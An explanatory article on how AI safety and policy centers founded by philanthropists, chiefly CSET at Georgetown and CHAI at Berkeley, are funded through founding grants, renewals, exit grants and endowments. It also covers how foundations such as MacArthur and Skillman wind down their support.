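# Grant renewals, endowments and exit plans at AI research centers founded by philanthropists

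## What kinds of money found and sustain an AI center?

AI safety and AI policy centers, many of them inside universities, study how advanced AI systems could cause harm and what engineers or governments can do about it. Several began with one large grant from one donor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown, started in 2019 with $55 million over five years. In Britain, the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds academic research, provided core funding of £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future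 of Intelligence at Cambridge, according to the philosopher Huw Price in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

These centers hire people for careers, but their funding is promised for only three to ten years, and the jobs can be as short as the grants. The University of Cambridge's 2024 job notice *Assistant Professor* advertised two posts at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to human survival. The two people hired would build a new master's course, do most of the teaching and seek outside research money, all on four-year contracts that would give them good reason to start looking for another job in year three. The university's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised another fixed-term post at the centre that December.

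How exposed a center is depends on who holds its money, who can stop it, and when.

### Donor, grantmaker and host university

The largest source of philanthropic money for AI safety is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna recounts in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple never hired staff for the foundation. They work through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker they co-founded, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants across all causes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

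Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps in making a grant. An investigator meets the prospective grantees, studies their plans and writes up the case for funding, and senior staff conditionally approve the grant. Coefficient then generally sends a formal recommendation to an organization that can fund it. This may be Good Ventures or a public charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which houses donor-advised funds (accounts that pay out on a donor's advice). That organization does the legal checks, gives final approval and transfers the money.

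A grant to a university center goes to the host university, because the center is part of the university and seldom a separate legal entity. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, reported that Open Philanthropy completed the agreements for its increased support "with university officials". The university employs the staff and keeps part of the grant for overhead, such as buildings and accounting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* caps that share at 10% of a grant's direct costs and calls the cap non-negotiable, so a university can keep at most $1 million of an $11 million grant. Funders can also pay for small jobs through a separate organization. In 2017, one such organization received $403,890, partly to hire contractors and part-time workers for CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

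Funding can therefore end in three separate places.

Coefficient Giving can decline to recommend a renewal, and it opens a new investigation only as the old grant nears its end.

The donor can also refuse funding, but it rarely rejects individual grants. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved have been funded, and in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. The donor exercises its power by choosing which fields to fund. In 2024 Good Ventures left a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and wrote that the decision was made by Good Ventures and "not by the staff of Open Philanthropy". A center could therefore lose its funding even if its grant investigator were fully satisfied with its work. The two organizations do overlap, since Tuna chairs both of the boards listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our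 Structure* and Moskovitz sits on both.

The host university can freeze hiring, turn money down or shut the center, regardless of what the donor wants. Oxford shut its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

The Leverhulme Trust is both donor and grantmaker, so a center it funds depends on only two bodies, the Trust and the host university. The university, however, bears more of the cost. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, the Trust pays no overheads and the university must supply the office space. The University of Glasgow, in *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, warns its academics that past centres have needed "significant in-kind contributions" from the schools and colleges behind the bid. Subsidizing a center from the start gives a university a stake in it, but also a continuing reason to ask whether it is worth the expense.

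### The forms of money

| Form | What it is | Who holds the money | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding grant | The first large grant, which pays for setting up a center and running it for a fixed number of years | The host university; the donor keeps any instalments it has not yet paid | The donor, at a mid-grant review or on other agreed terms; otherwise it ends on its end date |
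| Renewal | A later grant from the same funder that extends or enlarges its support | The funder until it pays, then the host university | The grantmaker or the donor, by saying no as the earlier grant runs out |
| General support | Money a center may spend on any of its work | The host university, or the center itself if it is independent | The funder, by not renewing it |
| Project grant | Money for one piece of work | As for general support | The funder, when the project or the term ends |
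| Exit grant | A last grant, also called a tie-off grant, that gives the recipient time to find other money | The recipient | The funder has already decided to stop; the grant sets the date |
| Spend-down fund | Capital that a donor gives at the start and the center uses up, with its returns, over a set number of years | The host university or a separate trust | No funder, after the transfer; it runs out on schedule, or sooner if investments do badly |
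| Endowment | Capital that the holder invests and keeps, so that the center lives on a yearly share of it | Usually the host university | Not the donor, after the gift; the holder can cut the yearly share, typically after losses |

Some of the rows overlap, so a renewal can also be general support. General support and project grants differ in what a center may spend the money on, while the other rows describe when the money comes and how long it lasts.

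Founding grants have become larger and quicker. Coefficient Giving's 2026 update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). It is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Coefficient also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

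A founding grant is more secure than any later promise, but it can still come into question before it ends. Leverhulme centres face a review partway through. At Georgetown, support depended partly on the founding director, Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support for the center's future plans. That gave it no legal right to take money back, but it shows that the funder was backing a leader as much as an institution.

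Renewals depend on what the funder has learned since making the grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, described informal phone calls with recipients about every six months, which were central to deciding whether to renew and for how much. At renewal, the investigator revisited the questions left open in the original write-up and scored its predictions. Davis also acknowledged that most grants for policy work or for building a research field produce no clear success or failure within their term. If so, renewal in this field is largely a judgment about people and direction, and a center cannot secure it by hitting targets.

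Some funders tell applicants from the start not to expect renewal. The Leverhulme Trust "will not normally award follow-on platform grants", according to guidance the Oxford Faculty of Law passed on to applicants, and the grant holder or the university is responsible for any continuation after the grant ends. The Trust offsets this by making long grants, and it is again inviting bids for ten-year centres, according to the University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026). Coefficient Giving's recent commitments are larger but shorter. It lists $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Both are independent organizations with no university backing.

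Most of the grants discussed here support a center's work as a whole. The $200,000 over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended for research by CHAI's graduate students and postdocs is closer to a project grant. General support gives a director much more freedom, though within limits. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told the student newspaper The Hoya that the funder trusted the center to pursue the mission written into its grant agreement with Georgetown (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). The distinction also matters when the work ends, because a recipient with restricted money left over must ask Coefficient Giving for an extension or return the balance.

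Of the ordinary kinds of funding, exit grants are the least often publicly labeled as such. One example is Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant (October 2023)*, which gave $1,866,559 in general support to a nonprofit that does safety research and advocacy, enough for about a year of operation.

With a spend-down fund or an endowment, the donor hands over the whole sum at the start and gives up the power to stop funding the center. This makes both attractive to a center but hard to get from a funder that likes to decide again every few years. A center's spend-down fund is different from a foundation's plan to "spend down." Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, intends to give away its entire fortune within its founders' lifetimes. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) refers to this ambition, but the plan does not itself give any center capital.

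Endowments can also be partial. The software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg gave several million dollars to endow a single professorship at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the centre, calling the gift "a step towards" making it permanent. The centre still needs money for everyone else who works there. The cost of endowing all their posts depends on the payout rate, the share of the capital that the holder spends each year, which is often 4 to 5 percent.

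### Runway

Runway is how long a center can operate on money it already has or that a funder has firmly promised. Suppose a center spends $6 million a year. It has $4 million in its account and a signed agreement for $8 million more. The total of $12 million gives it a runway of two years. A program officer's friendly remark about renewal doesn't extend the runway. If new hires raise spending to $8 million a year, the same money lasts 18 months.

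The actual runway may be shorter, because grants have end dates. Most of Coefficient Giving's awards have a termination date, by which the recipient must have spent the money or formally committed it, for example through a signed contract or a purchase order. The recipient must return the rest unless the funder agrees to an extension. Suppose the $4 million in the account comes from a grant that ends in six months. At $6 million a year, the center will spend $3 million of it by then. Unless it commits the last $1 million or gets an extension, it has $11 million in total to spend, enough for 22 months.

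Renewing a grant also takes time. Coefficient Giving says it usually investigates a complex or multi-year commitment for four to six months, and in 2024 the median American university then waited 50 days for payment. Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, and renewals can go faster than first grants. Still, based on those figures, the director would want to start discussing renewal six to eight months before the money runs out, which would leave little more than a year of undisturbed work after signing the last agreement.

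Suppose the center has 22 months of funding left and wants to hire a researcher on a four-year contract. More than half of that contract would depend on grants that nobody has signed. Either the host university must guarantee the difference or the center must offer a shorter contract.

### What can follow a founding grant

Renewal is the simplest outcome. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a second five-year grant to CHAI and described it as a renewal of the 2016 grant.

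Replacement means that other funders take over. The closest example is the Center for AI Safety, which received $1 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2024, after its exit grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*. The match is imperfect because the center is an independent nonprofit, and one gift does not show that other funders made up the whole loss. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* also list $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation across 2023 and 2024. That foundation holds donor-advised funds for Coefficient and many other donors, so the filings do not show whose money it was.

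A university absorbs a center by moving the center's costs onto its own budget. Cambridge has partly done this with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*, the university advertised a permanent post there, running to retirement age after five years' probation, and justified it by student demand for teaching. The Leverhulme Trust founded the centre for research, and a center that survives by teaching may change somewhat.

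The last possibility is closure, as at the Future of Humanity Institute.

A single center can combine several of these outcomes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has both an endowed chair and fixed-term assistant professors, so only some of its posts are permanent.

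## How were CSET and CHAI funded after their founding grants?

CSET and CHAI both followed the simplest of these paths, in which the founding funder gave again and gave more per year than before. CSET got its new money when its founding grant still had more than two years to run, while CHAI got its new money with only seven months left. Both new commitments were due to run out around the start of 2026, and neither center appears to have announced a successor of similar size.

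### CSET's grants from 2019 to 2021

Georgetown announced CSET's launch on February 28, 2019, according to *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019) by Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the founding grant for Open Philanthropy. The $55 million grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards at the time, which the funder explained partly by "the long commitment necessary to get a new center started". Spread evenly over five years, it came to $11 million a year.

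The funder acknowledged that advice to policymakers might come too early to be useful, because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative, and that CSET might do harm by prompting premature regulation. It made the grant anyway, calling it an "excellent bet", and set no date for ending its support. Two years later it began giving CSET more money.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Running total |
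|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of the center | $55.00 million |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | None stated | General support | $63.00 million |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support | $101.92 million |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | Project on dual-use research in the biosciences | $105.25 million |

On August 25, 2021, CSET announced that a new agreement had raised its funding above $100 million. CSET put the increase at $42 million and called it a "vote of confidence" from its main funder. No single grant in the table is for $42 million, but the two August grants total $42.25 million.

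The two grants came from different Open Philanthropy programs. Open Philanthropy made the larger one to "augment" its original support, particularly for work on security and AI, and Muehlhauser again investigated it. The smaller one came from the biosecurity program, had a different investigator, and was for a study of dual-use research, which is research that could also be used to cause harm. Good Ventures lists it under the same month. The smaller grant, about 8 percent of the $42 million total, was therefore project money for a different field.

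The claim of more than $100 million in total also depends on the January grant, which drew much less attention. The founding grant and the August grants alone come to $97.25 million. The Hoya called the August money CSET's third round of funding, but Dewey Murdick, by then the center's director, told the newspaper it was the second. He described the founding grant as "basically a risk" and the new money as "validation funding".

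The four grants average just over $15 million a year over the seven calendar years from 2019 to 2025. The text of CSET's announcement gives that period, and The Hoya also reported that CSET could now sustain itself through 2025. This average is therefore better than the $21 million a year implied by the announcement's headline, which says "over five years".

The second commitment raised CSET's annual funding by more than an average over the whole period suggests. Suppose CSET had spent its founding grant evenly until the end of August 2021 and had not yet touched the January money. It would have had about $26 million left from the founding grant and $50 million in new grants, or $76 million for the 52 months to the end of 2025. That is about $17.5 million a year, 60 percent more than the founding grant provided. The true figure may be higher, because new centers usually take time to hire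 and so spend less at first.

CSET had more than four years of funding left at that point. The August agreement came 29 months before the founding grant would have run out, in January 2024. It renewed the funder's support, but its first effect was to let the center grow. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by then and planned to use much of the new money to hire more.

If the new three-year grants began when they were awarded in August 2021, they would have ended in August 2024, well before the date through which CSET said it had funding. The grants may have started later, or CSET may have planned to spend the older money more slowly, but the payment schedule is not public. CSET also made grants to others. Helen Toner, one of its founding staff, ran what CSET called a "multimillion dollar technical grantmaking function", so not all of the center's income was available for its own researchers.

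### The departure of Jason Matheny

Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny, the founding director, left. He left after a little over two years. On March 8, 2021, CSET announced on Twitter that he had been appointed to the White House, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). FedScoop reported that Joel Hellman, the dean of Georgetown's school of foreign service, had written to the staff about the departure. Murdick, who had been the director of data science, became interim director.

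Five months later, the funder made the two August grants. After Matheny left, it committed 84 percent of the $50.25 million it added in 2021, so any reconsideration did not lead to a cut.

It is not public whether Open Philanthropy reassessed CSET when Matheny left. Its short descriptions of the August grants don't mention Matheny or assess Murdick. If the investigation took the four to six months that Coefficient Giving now gives as usual for a large commitment, it began between February and April 2021. The departure may have prompted the funder to look at the whole center again, but the two sides could equally have been discussing an expansion already when Matheny got his new job. The $8 million grant is even harder to interpret, because the funder made it in January, before his appointment became public, and didn't explain why CSET needed more money with three years of its founding grant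 left.

CSET attributed the August grants to its work and its effect on policy. That is a grantee's account of its own success, but it is plausible. The change of leadership was probably easier because Open Philanthropy already knew the center's new leaders. In 2019 it had praised the "strong qualifications" of a founding team that included Murdick, the new director, and Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET.

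Matheny's departure was also, in a way, what the funder had paid for, since one of CSET's founding goals was to prepare people for key roles in the policy community. When CSET announced the new agreement, it counted among its achievements former staff at the National Security Council and the White House science office, the two offices Matheny had joined. A director who left for a rival think tank, or after a quarrel with the university, would test the funder's support much more.

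### Hewlett's grants for CyberAI

Like Open Philanthropy, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation renewed its funding for CSET, giving $2 million over 24 months for CyberAI, a program on AI and cybersecurity. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* dates the award to November 11, 2019. The program was to study how attackers and defenders could use AI, and what accidents might happen in cyber operations. Ben Buchanan, a member of the founding team, was its principal investigator, according to CSET (2019).

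Hewlett later added $3 million, which CSET described as making "a total grant of $5 million over five years". If the new money covered the last three of those years, Hewlett paid $1 million a year throughout, so the renewal extended its support without increasing the annual amount. By the renewal, John Bansemer was directing CyberAI, so Hewlett, too, had renewed under a different leader from the one it first backed.

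CSET reported that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data for social purposes, gave CyberAI another $500,000, partly for research on education and the workforce. These gifts show that CSET could attract other foundations early on, but only on a limited scale. Hewlett's $5 million is less than a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy committed, and it supported one program among several. A million dollars a year can sustain a small team but could not have paid for a center of more than 50 people.

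### Who has paid for CSET since 2025

CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the donors who made gifts in 2025. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them.

| Size of gift in 2025 | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | Craig Falls; Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Hewlett Foundation; Smith Richardson Foundation; NobleReach Foundation; Eric Schmidt |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple; Forterra; Leidos |
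| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation; Joel Farquhar; NVIDIA; Richard Danzig |

The list shows only who gave money that year, so Open Philanthropy's absence from it does not show what money CSET was spending or what Open Philanthropy, formerly its main funder, has since decided. The two grants of August 2021 had three-year terms, so Open Philanthropy may have paid the last of that money in 2024 or earlier, and CSET could then have spent it through 2025 as planned.

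The brackets give some idea of how much the other donors could support. If every donor gave the minimum for its bracket, the total would be about $2.4 million. Even if the eleven donors below the top bracket all gave the maximum, they would contribute less than $4.4 million. Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, would have had to give more than $10.6 million between them for the total to reach CSET's earlier average of $15 million a year. The brackets allow for that, but there is no other evidence for it.

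Hewlett's 2025 gift is mildly encouraging because it may be new money. A five-year period starting with its first award would have ended in November 2024, so the gift was either that or a late payment. Companies other than Google gave little. Apple, Forterra and Leidos each gave less than $100,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

CSET's *Funding Policy* has a second, undated list of donors, in which only Open Philanthropy is in the bracket of $10 million or more. The amounts seem to be totals over several years, because Hewlett and NobleReach are in the bracket above $1 million, higher than their 2025 gifts alone would place them. Six donors are in that bracket, including Falls, Google.org and the Musk Foundation. CSET has therefore raised significant sums from other donors, but each has given less in total than Open Philanthropy's founding grant averaged per year.

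Toner replaced Murdick and became CSET's interim executive director on September 2, 2025, four months before the end of the period the 2021 agreement was meant to cover. Murdick stayed at Georgetown and now works on AI in teaching, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. The center also hired Cara LaPointe as director of analysis and set up a six-member advisory board that includes Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

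In CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026), Toner wrote that the center had used the transition for a strategic review. It chose four priorities:

- the American and Chinese technology industries
- the responsible use of AI in national security
- Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract usable data from scientific papers
- the security and governance of the most advanced AI

Most of this continues what CSET already did. Toner did not present the review as a response to funding, and CSET has not publicly linked the change of director to funding either. The end of a seven-year commitment is an obvious reason to review plans and recruit well-connected advisers, but so is the arrival of a new director. The letter closes with "We can't do it without your support," and the annual report also invites companies and foundations to join CSET Forum, a membership program for supporters,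 which is a sensible way to find donors.

### CHAI's grants, direct and indirect

CHAI began much smaller. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced CHAI's founding grant on August 29 of that year. The center's director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, estimated that it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, if fully funded. The grant provided $1.1 million a year, which was 16 percent of the full budget and less than Russell's lower estimate for the first year.

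When Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant to CHAI, it knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology), $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that money already had a use. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Competition for that funding was strong and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait for it.

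Some later grants for CHAI went to Berkeley, and others went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organization that hired contractors for the center from 2017.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | UC Berkeley | Launch of the center |
| 2017 | $403,890 | None stated | BERI | Partly contractors and part-time workers for CHAI |
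| November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years | UC Berkeley | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | Two years | BERI | Machine learning researchers and other support for CHAI |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | UC Berkeley | Renewal of the founding grant |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | None stated | BERI | A computing cluster for CHAI |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Two years | BERI | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

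The grants to Berkeley total $17.7 million and those to BERI $2.7 million, roughly an eighth of the combined total. Not all of the 2017 grant was for CHAI, but the table also leaves out a January 2019 grant to BERI, which Open Philanthropy has mentioned without giving the amount.

The indirect grants paid for costs that would fit awkwardly into a university budget. In November 2019, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* recorded a small grant for students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy gave BERI more than three times as much that month, including a year's pay for machine learning researchers whom BERI would employ. The next grant paid for an "in-house compute cluster" and a part-time administrator for it, according to Open Philanthropy. After that, Open Philanthropy supported interns. Each of these grants was short or paid for a single purchase, so CHAI's funding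 combined one long commitment with several brief ones.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021, seven months before the founding grant was due to end. The renewal raised the yearly rate to $2.4 million, more than double the first grant's but only 34 percent of the $7 million that Russell gave as what the center could spend with full funding. The BERI grants added to this, but even if CHAI had used the whole cluster grant and half the intern grant in one year, Open Philanthropy's support that year would have been about $3.8 million. CHAI could clearly do its work on less than $7 million, though.

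Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the renewal in April 2024 without giving the earlier figure. The EA Forum's community wiki entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. If that total covers only the three grants made directly to Berkeley, the renewal was then about $11.4 million, and the update added between $500,000 and $600,000. An increase of about 5 percent looks more like an adjustment than a new decision about the center's future.

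The wiki also lists smaller contributions from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (just under $780,000) and Effective Altruism Funds (a little more than $120,000). Open Philanthropy had given about nineteen times their combined total. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described CHAI as supported by "gifts from independent donors", which is accurate but gives little indication of how unequal the gifts were. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, supported by the NSF, in October 2022, six years after its launch.

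### The funder's forecast for CHAI

When Open Philanthropy made CHAI's founding grant, it recorded a 50 percent chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

Both parts had to come true, so the funder must have thought each was at least 50 percent likely. The spending target was almost twice what the founding grant provided in an average year, so CHAI could reach it only by finding other money or using up the grant early.

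CHAI probably met both parts of the forecast, which fell due in August 2018. An outside estimate put its planned budget for 2019 at around $3 million. That does not establish what CHAI was spending in August 2018, but a center about to spend $3 million had probably passed $2 million already. As for reputation, Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* reported that Open Philanthropy recommended CHAI as one of the highest-impact organizations working on AI alignment. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, relied on the judgment of Daniel Dewey, who investigated grants to BERI for Open Philanthropy, and cited his 2017 advice to individual donors as evidence that CHAI was helping the technical field grow.

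Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published its own verdict on whether the forecast came true. Success would have been a weak argument for renewal, because the forecast was about whether CHAI would become a functioning center with a decent reputation, not whether its research would make AI safer. The renewal more than doubled CHAI's yearly funding, and Open Philanthropy publicly explained it in one sentence about expanding research and student training.

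### After the 2021 grant to CHAI

The renewal's five years, counted from January 2021, ended in January 2026. No public grant appears to have replaced it, although grantmakers can publish awards late and some gifts never become public.

CHAI may have had money left and an extension to spend it, since a university center that hires more slowly than planned can easily reach the end of its grant term with a balance. Other donors may have contributed, or Coefficient may have made a grant it has not yet listed. Coefficient may also have let its support lapse. CHAI has not published accounts that would show which of these happened, so an outsider cannot tell how long its current funding will last.

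### Two patterns of renewal

Open Philanthropy treated CSET as an organization to scale up. It committed a large sum that covered most of the center's budget, long before the center needed it. CHAI got a more conventional renewal near the end of its founding grant's term, with small grants in between for costs the main grant did not cover. CSET received an average of $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025, while CHAI's direct grants averaged $1.9 million a year from August 2016 to January 2026.

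CSET's funding was more secure while it lasted. Its managers could plan more than four years ahead, whereas CHAI, at the end of 2020, had about eight months left on its founding grant. But early renewal postpones the funding gap and makes it larger. CSET used its security to build a large staff, and it now needs far more money than its other known donors have been giving. CHAI also grew, but it was built around people with other employers. When Founders Pledge profiled it, the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of five. Professors don't usually lose their jobs when a grant ends, but the students, postdocs and staff are at much greater risk.

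The early renewal may also have given CSET less reason to look for other donors while it was still growing. Hewlett had supported one of the center's programs since 2019, but in 2021 CSET's main funder committed more than eight times what Hewlett would eventually give. CHAI had a smaller funding gap but was no more successful at filling it, at least up to 2022. Neither center appears to have found a second donor of comparable size by the time its main funder's money was due to run out.

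## Have funders said when they will leave, and how do they leave?

Open Philanthropy gave the length of each grant when it published its reasons for founding CSET and CHAI, but not how long it expected to keep supporting each center. Some other foundations have been more explicit about leaving. The closest comparison is the Hewlett Foundation, which paid to start three university centers in 2014, ended the whole program on a planned date and commissioned an outside evaluation as it left.

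### What the founding documents said

Open Philanthropy's write-up of CSET's founding grant has a section headed "Goals and plans for follow-up", which lists three goals but no follow-up plans. CSET was to assess technology developments around the world, write briefings with practical options for policymakers, and train people for policy jobs. A center never finishes work of this kind, so neither side could use the goals to decide when the funding should end. The write-up doesn't name anyone who might fund CSET after the grant's five years, though the private grant agreement may include more detail.

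Open Philanthropy gave more thought to permanence in its write-up of CHAI's founding grant. It had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and its impression was that the successful ones very often funded new academic centers. It hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of computer science. Ordinary science funders could then eventually take over, but Open Philanthropy did not draw that conclusion or suggest a date. It argued for a long grant because Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money and would find it easier to recruit with long-term support. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 for another five years, it again published no plan for what would follow.

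The Leverhulme Trust's fixed ten-year term, by contrast, gave Cambridge a decade to decide which posts to move onto its own budget. A fixed term suits the Trust better than it would suit Open Philanthropy, because a charity that funds academic research broadly can count a center as a success if it does ten years of good work and closes. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and nobody could say in 2016 or 2019 how long that would take. That is a fair reason for not naming an end date, but it doesn't explain why the write-ups also omit how much notice a center would get if Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding it.

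### Exit grants in practice

Open Philanthropy has ended its support for a grantee with a final grant at least three times. One of these grants went to Future of Research, a nonprofit that aimed to improve how scientific research works. In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 over two years for the group. It later added a final $150,000 in general support, equal to one more year at the old rate, while the group looked for other funders. Open Philanthropy explained that it had given science policy less attention than it had expected and did not feel "in a position to properly evaluate" the group's work.

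Future of Research could not have prevented this by doing better work, because the funder had turned its attention elsewhere, as Good Ventures did on a larger scale in 2024. But the published explanation was still useful. Laila Bell of the Skillman Foundation, which funds work in Detroit, warned in Grantmakers In Health's *Responsible Exits* (2026) that a departing funder sends a signal whether it means to or not, and that people invent their own reasons if it gives none. This danger is greater when other donors rely on the departing funder's judgment. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion when it recommended CHAI, so an unexplained exit could cost CHAI other donors' money as well as Open Philanthropy's.

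Another exit grant went to Charity Science Health, which sent text-message reminders about immunization in India. According to Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science Health*, the charity evaluator GiveWell decided in May 2019 to stop supporting the group. That December, the group received a final grant of $214,425 to cover its operating costs through May 2020, a year after the decision.

The 2023 exit grant to the Center for AI Safety covered about a year of operation, so all three grants covered between six months and a year. CSET's funding has averaged $15 million a year, so a comparable exit grant could cost as much as $15 million, eight times the Center for AI Safety's grant.

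A year is a short time to replace a main funder. A large grant can take six to eight months from the start of the investigation to the first payment, so the center would have to find and interest a new funder within the first four to six months. A small nonprofit that needs $150,000 might manage this with one or two gifts, but a center that needs $15 million would probably have to persuade several large donors at once.

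### What careful exits require

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, developed a more detailed approach in 2015, when its president, Julia Stasch, dropped several major programs, including housing and juvenile justice. Stasch and the program staff devised four ways of ending support, which Inside Philanthropy described in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2023). Which one they used depended on what kind of support a group had received and for how long.

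MacArthur ended some support outright, but only for groups that could lose the money without "catastrophic disruption", typically because the work was at an early stage or the grant paid for one specific proposal. Groups with a longer relationship got tie-off grants over several years. When MacArthur closed a long-running initiative, it used what Stasch called legacy grantmaking, which tried to secure the progress already made and could cost more than the foundation had been spending. It also made time-limited "capstone" investments to prepare particular grantees for the future. In Mexico, for example, it put its remaining effort into groups that wanted midwifery to have a secure place in the national health system.

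A newer framework comes from three people who work on evaluation and learning inside foundations. In *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026), Bell, Teleki and Vazquez set out seven principles:

- plan the exit when entering the field
- draw up an exit strategy with a timeline
- communicate clearly and often
- build fair relationships with grantees
- help grantees to sustain themselves
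- make sure the foundation has the staff to manage the exit
- record and share what it learned

| Way of leaving | Notice | Final money | Help in finding successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur: support ends | No period given | None | None mentioned |
| MacArthur: tie-off grants | Close consultation with the grantee | Several years, with the length and amount depending on the grantee's needs | None mentioned |
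| MacArthur: legacy grantmaking | Three or four years for some programs | Possibly more than before | Introductions to new funders |
| MacArthur: capstone investment | No period given | One investment, limited in time | Preparation for the future |
| Framework by Bell and colleagues | A statement at the outset of when or why the funder would leave | A step-down of at least one year, designed around the grantees it would hurt most | Investment in the grantee's own capacity throughout the relationship |

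By Stasch's test, a center that gets most of its budget from one donor would qualify for at least several years of tie-off grants, because abruptly losing that support would be catastrophic. Open Philanthropy's known exit grants are closer to the framework's one-year minimum, and the one to Charity Science Health lasted less than a year.

The Skillman Foundation's recent exit was more generous. Bell told Grantmakers In Health that the foundation reduced its funding over three years and gave more to small and grassroots groups, which stood to suffer most. It also gave them separate money for planning, fundraising and similar work, because it had learned from earlier studies that nonprofits tend to spend everything on the people they serve, even when they urgently need to find new donors. A research center could easily make the same mistake by using its exit grant to keep every researcher for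 another year without hiring anyone to raise money.

Some funders create a new grantmaking fund when they leave. The Center for Effective Philanthropy gives two examples: the Kellogg Foundation created Fondo Baobá when it left Brazil in 2011, and MacArthur set up a fund in Mexico in 2020. The Center also reports that one group of funders is beginning to agree that tie-off grants should last several years and come with other kinds of help.

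MacArthur has since been winding down another set of large programs. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, it is giving tie-off grants and training, and telling other donors where gaps will open, which has already brought new support for work on criminal justice and climate. Grantees praised its openness, and one said MacArthur had been clear with it since 2022. Because MacArthur had supported them generously and might do so again, their praise is better evidence of how it treated them than of how well they will survive.

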